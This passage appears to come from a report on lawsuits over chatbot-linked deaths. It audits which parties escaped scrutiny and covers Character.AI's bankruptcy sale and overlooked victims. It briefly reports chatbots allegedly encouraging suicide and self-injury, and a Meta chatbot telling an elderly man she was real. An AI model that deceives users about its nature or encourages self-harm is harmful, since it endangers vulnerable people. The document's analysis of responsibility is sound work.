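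Cost explains OpenAI's choice better than Character.AI's. Parental controls let OpenAI keep its teenage users, whereas Character.AI gave up about two million of its own. Giving them up may still have been cheaper than defending more lawsuits. Researchers could test this by checking whether chatbot companies that nobody had sued added the same controls in the same months. If they did, blame for a particular death was not the main cause of the controls.

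A company that needs to act quickly also tends to choose measures it has already partly built. OpenAI delivered parental controls in five weeks and X changed Grok in eleven days, while Ofcom's investigation was still open after nine months. OpenAI said its work was already under way, which suggests that the Raine suit may have changed the release date more than the plan. OpenAI's internal schedules from before August 2025 would show whether that is true, and lawyers in the California cases could ask for them.

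None of this would show whether blame affects which safety measures the public supports. An experiment that varied the parent's role in a death linked to a chatbot could also test this if it asked people which measures they supported.

The school bans will provide another test in 2027, when both districts are due to replace them with longer-term policies. The districts dropped their first bans within months, when no family had sued over a chatbot death and few parents had organised against AI in schools. If they keep the new bans, it will be hard to tell how much the deaths contributed and how much the campaigns did. If they drop them again while parents still blame chatbots, blame will have done less to keep the bans in place than the campaigners expect.

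## Who escapes scrutiny

The school bans created work for schools, which hardly anyone had blamed. Many other parties involved in an AI harm get neither blame nor work. Some did nothing wrong, but others escape scrutiny for reasons that have little to do with their conduct, such as a secret settlement or a lack of money.

### How a party drops out of view

Some parties cannot be held responsible through a lawsuit. Teachers and students who survived the Uvalde shooting sued the state police and the county over the police response, but the Texas courts dismissed the suit before trial.

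More often, a defendant avoids a jury's scrutiny by paying to settle. Snap settled with Kaley before her trial. In the second Los Angeles trial over social media, Snap was the only defendant left after Meta settled, according to Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*. Snap then settled too, so no jury has weighed its part in any of the Los Angeles test cases. Plaintiffs can also end the scrutiny by withdrawing. A 15-year-old Californian dropped her suit against Meta, Google and Snap before an October trial, and her lawyer said she had chosen to move on with her life, according to Free Press Journal's *Teen Drops Lawsuit Against Meta, Google & Snap Ahead Of October Trial*. Families had filed more than 3,300 similar suits in California.

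Even a well-known party can escape scrutiny when the records of what it knew are sealed. The Tumbler Ridge killer's chat logs stayed sealed until a judge ordered that they be released on 8 December 2026, ten months after the shooting. Plaintiffs' lawyers also have little reason to sue a party without money, because they usually work for a share of the award. Character.AI now has almost no money.

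Investors seldom make good subjects for news stories about AI harms. A reporter can quote a chatbot's replies to a child from a chat log, but investors don't exchange messages with the child. The venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz backed Character.AI, which was worth more than $1 billion in March 2023 with no revenue, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. Megan Garcia did not sue the firm, and the article mentions it only as evidence of Character.AI's early success.

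### An audit of three cases

Anyone can check who escaped scrutiny in a case by listing every party that plausibly played a part, then looking for each one in the news reports, the list of defendants, the verdict or settlement, and the safety measures that followed. The list needs to be made before reading the coverage, because someone who starts with the coverage will find only the parties it mentions.

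In the table, "named" means prominent coverage or a public filing connects the party with the harm, whether or not it blames the party. "Bound" means a later measure makes the party act differently or limits what it can do. A dash means the party appears in neither the main coverage nor the lawsuit.

| Party | Garcia | Raine | K.G.M. |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Named, bound | Named, bound | Named, bound |
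| Family | Named | Named | Named |
| School | Named | – | Named |
| Therapist or doctor | Named | – | Named |
| Company behind the product | Character.AI: named, sued, settled, bound | OpenAI: named, sued, bound | Meta: named, sued, ordered to pay, bound. YouTube: named, sued, ordered to pay |
| Other companies | Google: named, sued, settled | Another AI service and a website: named by OpenAI | TikTok and Snap: named, sued, settled |
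| Founders or executives | Shazeer and De Freitas: named, sued, settled | Altman: named, sued | Zuckerberg: named |
| Investors | Andreessen Horowitz: named | Up to ten, not yet identified: sued | – |
| App stores | – | – | – |
| Regulators | – | – | – |

Garcia and Kaley sued a total of eight defendants, counting Google once as Character.AI's partner and once as YouTube's owner. Meta and YouTube are the only two whose court-ordered payments are publicly known. Families appear in all three cases, but nobody sued them. Teenagers face limits in all three, since they lost access to Character.AI's open-ended chats, get a restricted ChatGPT and have time limits on Instagram. No measure applies to the founders or the investors.

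The audit has serious limits. It covers only three famous cases, so it misses deaths and injuries that nobody reported or sued over. It marks a party as "named" whether the party got a passing mention or a month of headlines. The measures also had other causes. Meta's time limits, for example, came from its settlement with the states, not from Kaley's verdict. A second reader might mark some cells differently, and a wider search would probably fill some of the dashes. Two people could reduce these problems by separately marking the same fixed set of articles and comparing their answers.

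Above all, a dash is not evidence of guilt. A school may be missing because it had no part in the death.

### Google's position behind Character.AI

Google's share of responsibility is especially hard to judge. Harrison Dupré reports that Google paid $2.7 billion in a 2024 deal in which it rehired Shazeer and De Freitas and hired dozens of their colleagues. Google got a non-exclusive licence to Character.AI's technology but did not buy the company. The company's employees took over ownership, according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*.

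A company that merges with another takes on its liabilities, including claims over past injuries, while a company that hires people and pays for a licence generally does not. Google hired Character.AI's founders and licensed its technology, so the app and most of the legal risk stayed with Character.AI, a much smaller company. If Google had bought Character.AI and kept it as a subsidiary, courts would normally still have treated the liabilities as the subsidiary's own, but Google would have had to choose between paying them and letting a company it owned go bankrupt over claims about children's deaths.

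No public evidence shows that Google structured the deal this way to avoid lawsuits. Garcia sued weeks after the founders left, and large technology companies made several similar deals that year. Critics mostly explained those deals as a way to avoid merger reviews by competition authorities.

The deal also can't have contributed to Sewell Setzer's death, because he died in February 2024, months before it. Garcia's case against Google therefore depended on whether Google had helped Character.AI earlier. If someone died after the deal, their family could also ask what Google learned about the app's young users when it examined the company before paying $2.7 billion. Because the cases were settled, no jury has answered either question.

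Shazeer has since moved again and now works at OpenAI.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. This lets a company keep operating while a court supervises the sale of its assets or a plan to pay its debts. Character.AI's chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* attributes the filing mainly to the high cost of development and reports debts of more than $50 million.

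In a court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), Character.AI listed its high costs first and "potential litigation related liabilities" second. It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to Faisal's *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (2026). Some of that went on defending lawsuits and investigations, but outsiders can't tell how much, so it would be wrong to say that the families' lawsuits destroyed the company.

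A bankruptcy filing automatically pauses most suits for money against the company. An injured person has to submit a claim and wait with the other creditors. There may be many of them, since the company's list of creditors and other interested parties has more than 200 names. States can usually go on enforcing their own laws. The Kentucky Attorney General sued in January 2026, alleging that Character.AI's chatbots encourage suicide and self-injury. The state could therefore still seek changes to the app but would have to wait for any money.

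The auction took place on 1 December. Character.AI announced the results in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026):

| Buyer | What it gets | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC | The brand, website, apps, AI models and adult users' accounts | Over $32 million, partly in cash |
| Disney | A permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of the technology, and some of the company's legal claims | $20 million |

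Faisal reports that a New York venture fund registered the company Smirks and Pangs in November. The company's bid included $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The two sales would bring in $44.7 million in cash, less than Character.ai's debts even before it pays the lawyers and bankers who ran the sale.

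### What the sale means for claimants

When a company goes bankrupt, injured people are usually paid alongside suppliers and other ordinary creditors, after secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy. Suppose $15 million remains for ordinary creditors whose claims total $60 million. Each would get 25 cents on the dollar, so a family with a $4 million claim would receive $1 million. The family could receive more if the company's liability insurance covers the harm.

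The family probably can't pursue the new owner for the rest. Character.AI is selling its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The contract that Smirks and Pangs signed on 16 November also depends on a court order finding that the buyer has no liability for "any user interactions" before the sale closes (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*). The buyer later raised its bid, so the final terms may differ. The judge has yet to approve them, and the hearing is on 7 and 8 December.

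Such orders leave more money for creditors, including injured families, because bidders would offer much less for a company if they had to answer for its past. But the orders are hard on anyone who discovers the harm late. Parents who learn in 2027 what a chatbot told their child in 2025 may find that the old company has no money left and that its buyer is not liable.

Google matters more in a new suit over an old harm, because it and Character.AI's founders may be the only defendants who can pay. Under joint and several liability, the family could collect Character.AI's share of the damages from Google if a jury found Google at fault, but under proportionate liability it would never collect that share.

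Garcia settled before the bankruptcy, but that may not have fully protected her. According to Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, the court did not dismiss her case until October 2026, the month Character.AI filed for bankruptcy. Because the settlement terms are secret, outsiders cannot tell whether Character.AI had already paid its share or whether Google paid most of the settlement.

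Users' conversations are also part of the sale. Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that thirty-nine states and the District of Columbia asked for nine conditions on the data, and that the company's template for the sale contract left out all nine. Character.AI now says that no accounts or data of under-18s will go to the buyer. Before that announcement, Jones had argued that removing the chats would not be enough, because models trained on them may retain traces. He points out that the Federal Trade Commission has made other companies destroy models built with improperly obtained data, and he wants the court to pause the sale until someone has established how Character.AI built its models.

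Deleting a child's chats prevents strangers from reading them, but it may also destroy the only evidence for a family that has not yet sued. The court could resolve this by having an independent custodian keep the minors' records for a fixed period and give families, but not the buyer, access to them.

Disney reportedly also agreed to pay $60 million to hire 66 of Character.AI's employees. For the second time, a much larger company is acquiring staff and a licence without taking responsibility for the app's past.

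### App stores, schools, clinicians and regulators

Apple and Google decide which apps their stores carry, and parents see an app's age rating before they download it. The stores therefore have a plausible part in a child's use of a chatbot, but there is little evidence that they failed in any particular death. The states suing OpenAI complain about ChatGPT's age ratings but blame OpenAI for them. The senators who wanted both stores to act against Grok treated them as able to stop the harm, but not as its cause. Google's role as an app store operator also received little attention in the Garcia case.

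Schools more often appear as plaintiffs, as in the social media litigation. Sewell Setzer withdrew from his teachers, so it is reasonable to ask whether anyone at school noticed. But teenagers withdraw for many reasons, and his withdrawal doesn't show that anyone was careless.

Clinicians had a better opportunity to ask what their patients were doing online. Setzer saw a therapist while nobody in his family knew about the chatbot, and Meta emphasized that none of Kaley's therapists had identified social media as the cause of her illness. A court would judge a therapist by what competent colleagues did at the time, and in 2023 few of them would have asked a teenager about companion chatbots. That excuse is weaker today, because a therapist who has read about these cases and never asks a withdrawn 14-year-old about chatbots is taking a known risk.

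News coverage seldom treats regulators as a cause of past deaths and mostly presents them as the people who should prevent more. No American authority had to approve Character.AI before children could use it. Kentucky sued about 15 months after Garcia did, when the app had over 20 million monthly users by the state's count. The delay is partly understandable, because regulators without the power to test a product learn about its dangers from lawsuits, like everyone else. Legislators could have given them that power, but are even harder to sue than regulators.

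### Overlooked victims

Victims can also lose public attention. The best-known chatbot cases concern American teenagers, but a Belgian man in his thirties died by suicide in 2023 after talking to a chatbot on the app Chai for six weeks. His widow gave the logs to journalists, and his death made news in several countries, but there is no known lawsuit over it. Garcia sued a year and a half after his death, and many more American suits followed.

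The father of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old American, has sued over his son's death after long conversations with Google's Gemini, and several other families have sued OpenAI in cases involving adults. Safety measures cover adults less well than lawsuits do, because age prediction, parental alerts and Character.AI's ban protect only minors. None of them would have helped a 76-year-old man in New Jersey who died in 2025 after falling on his way to meet "Big sis Billie", a Meta chatbot that had told him she was real. He had begun to have episodes of confusion, but Meta's age checks would have classed him as an adult.

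People outside the United States depend heavily on American courts. Charbel Habib sued in San Francisco over his son's death in Lebanon, and families from Tumbler Ridge in Canada also sued in California. A family without an American lawyer may have no realistic way to sue there. In March 2026, two women aged 18 and 20 died in Surat, India, and police said both had searched for information on ChatGPT. Their deaths have received far less attention than Adam Raine's. Some of the difference may reflect the evidence, since police described searches rather than months of intimate conversation. Language also matters, because the AI Incident Database relies almost entirely on reports in English.

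Automated decisions in welfare and policing harm people less visibly. Because of a computer system's errors, Michigan wrongly accused about 40,000 people of unemployment fraud between 2013 and 2015 and took money from many of them. When they sued, the state argued that citizens could not claim damages from it for violating its own constitution, and it settled for $20 million only in 2022. In 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft he did not commit after facial-recognition software matched his driving-licence photograph to a blurry picture of the thief. The city settled with him in 2024 and restricted how its police use such matches.

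These cases show that such victims can win something, but not whether they win less often than the families of teenagers. Their harms are harder to report, because there is no conversation to quote and the loss may be a few thousand dollars spread over thousands of people. They also face a government that may be immune from suit. A researcher could test the suspicion by recording the victim's age, country and kind of harm for every incident in one year of the AI Incident Database, then checking court records for a suit. The count would still miss people who never learned that a computer had made the decision.

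### Too few causes or too many

A strong case against a developer can draw attention away from failures of care. Garcia's lawyers had no reason to ask why a boy in treatment could spend months with a chatbot without any professional finding out, and Character.AI settled before its lawyers had to raise the question in front of a jury. If therapists lack training or schools have too few counsellors, the next child will face the same problem with a different app. Critics who call AI a scapegoat are right about this risk, even if they misjudge the companies.

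Lawsuits are poorly suited to finding such failures because each side looks only for facts that help it. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB could name four parties partly because its job was not to decide who should pay. Panels of doctors, police and social workers in American states take a similar approach when they review children's deaths, but they usually keep their findings on individual cases confidential. A panel could still publish what it learned about chatbots in general without identifying a child.

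A long list of causes can let everyone escape blame. OpenAI's answer to the Raines' lawsuit named the boy, his illness, the people around him and other companies, and a jury could conclude that a death with so many causes was nobody's fault. The audit table can also mislead, because its ten rows are the same size and make each party's part look equal.

A fair division of blame depends on what each party knew, when, and what it could have done. Raine's parents did not see his conversations with ChatGPT, while OpenAI's software had flagged hundreds of his messages. By that standard, the parents' and OpenAI's roles are far from equal, although both deserve scrutiny.

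Judging parties by what they knew could reward a company for not looking for problems. If OpenAI had never monitored conversations, the Raines' lawyers would have had no flags to count. Courts can prevent this by asking what a careful company would have found out.
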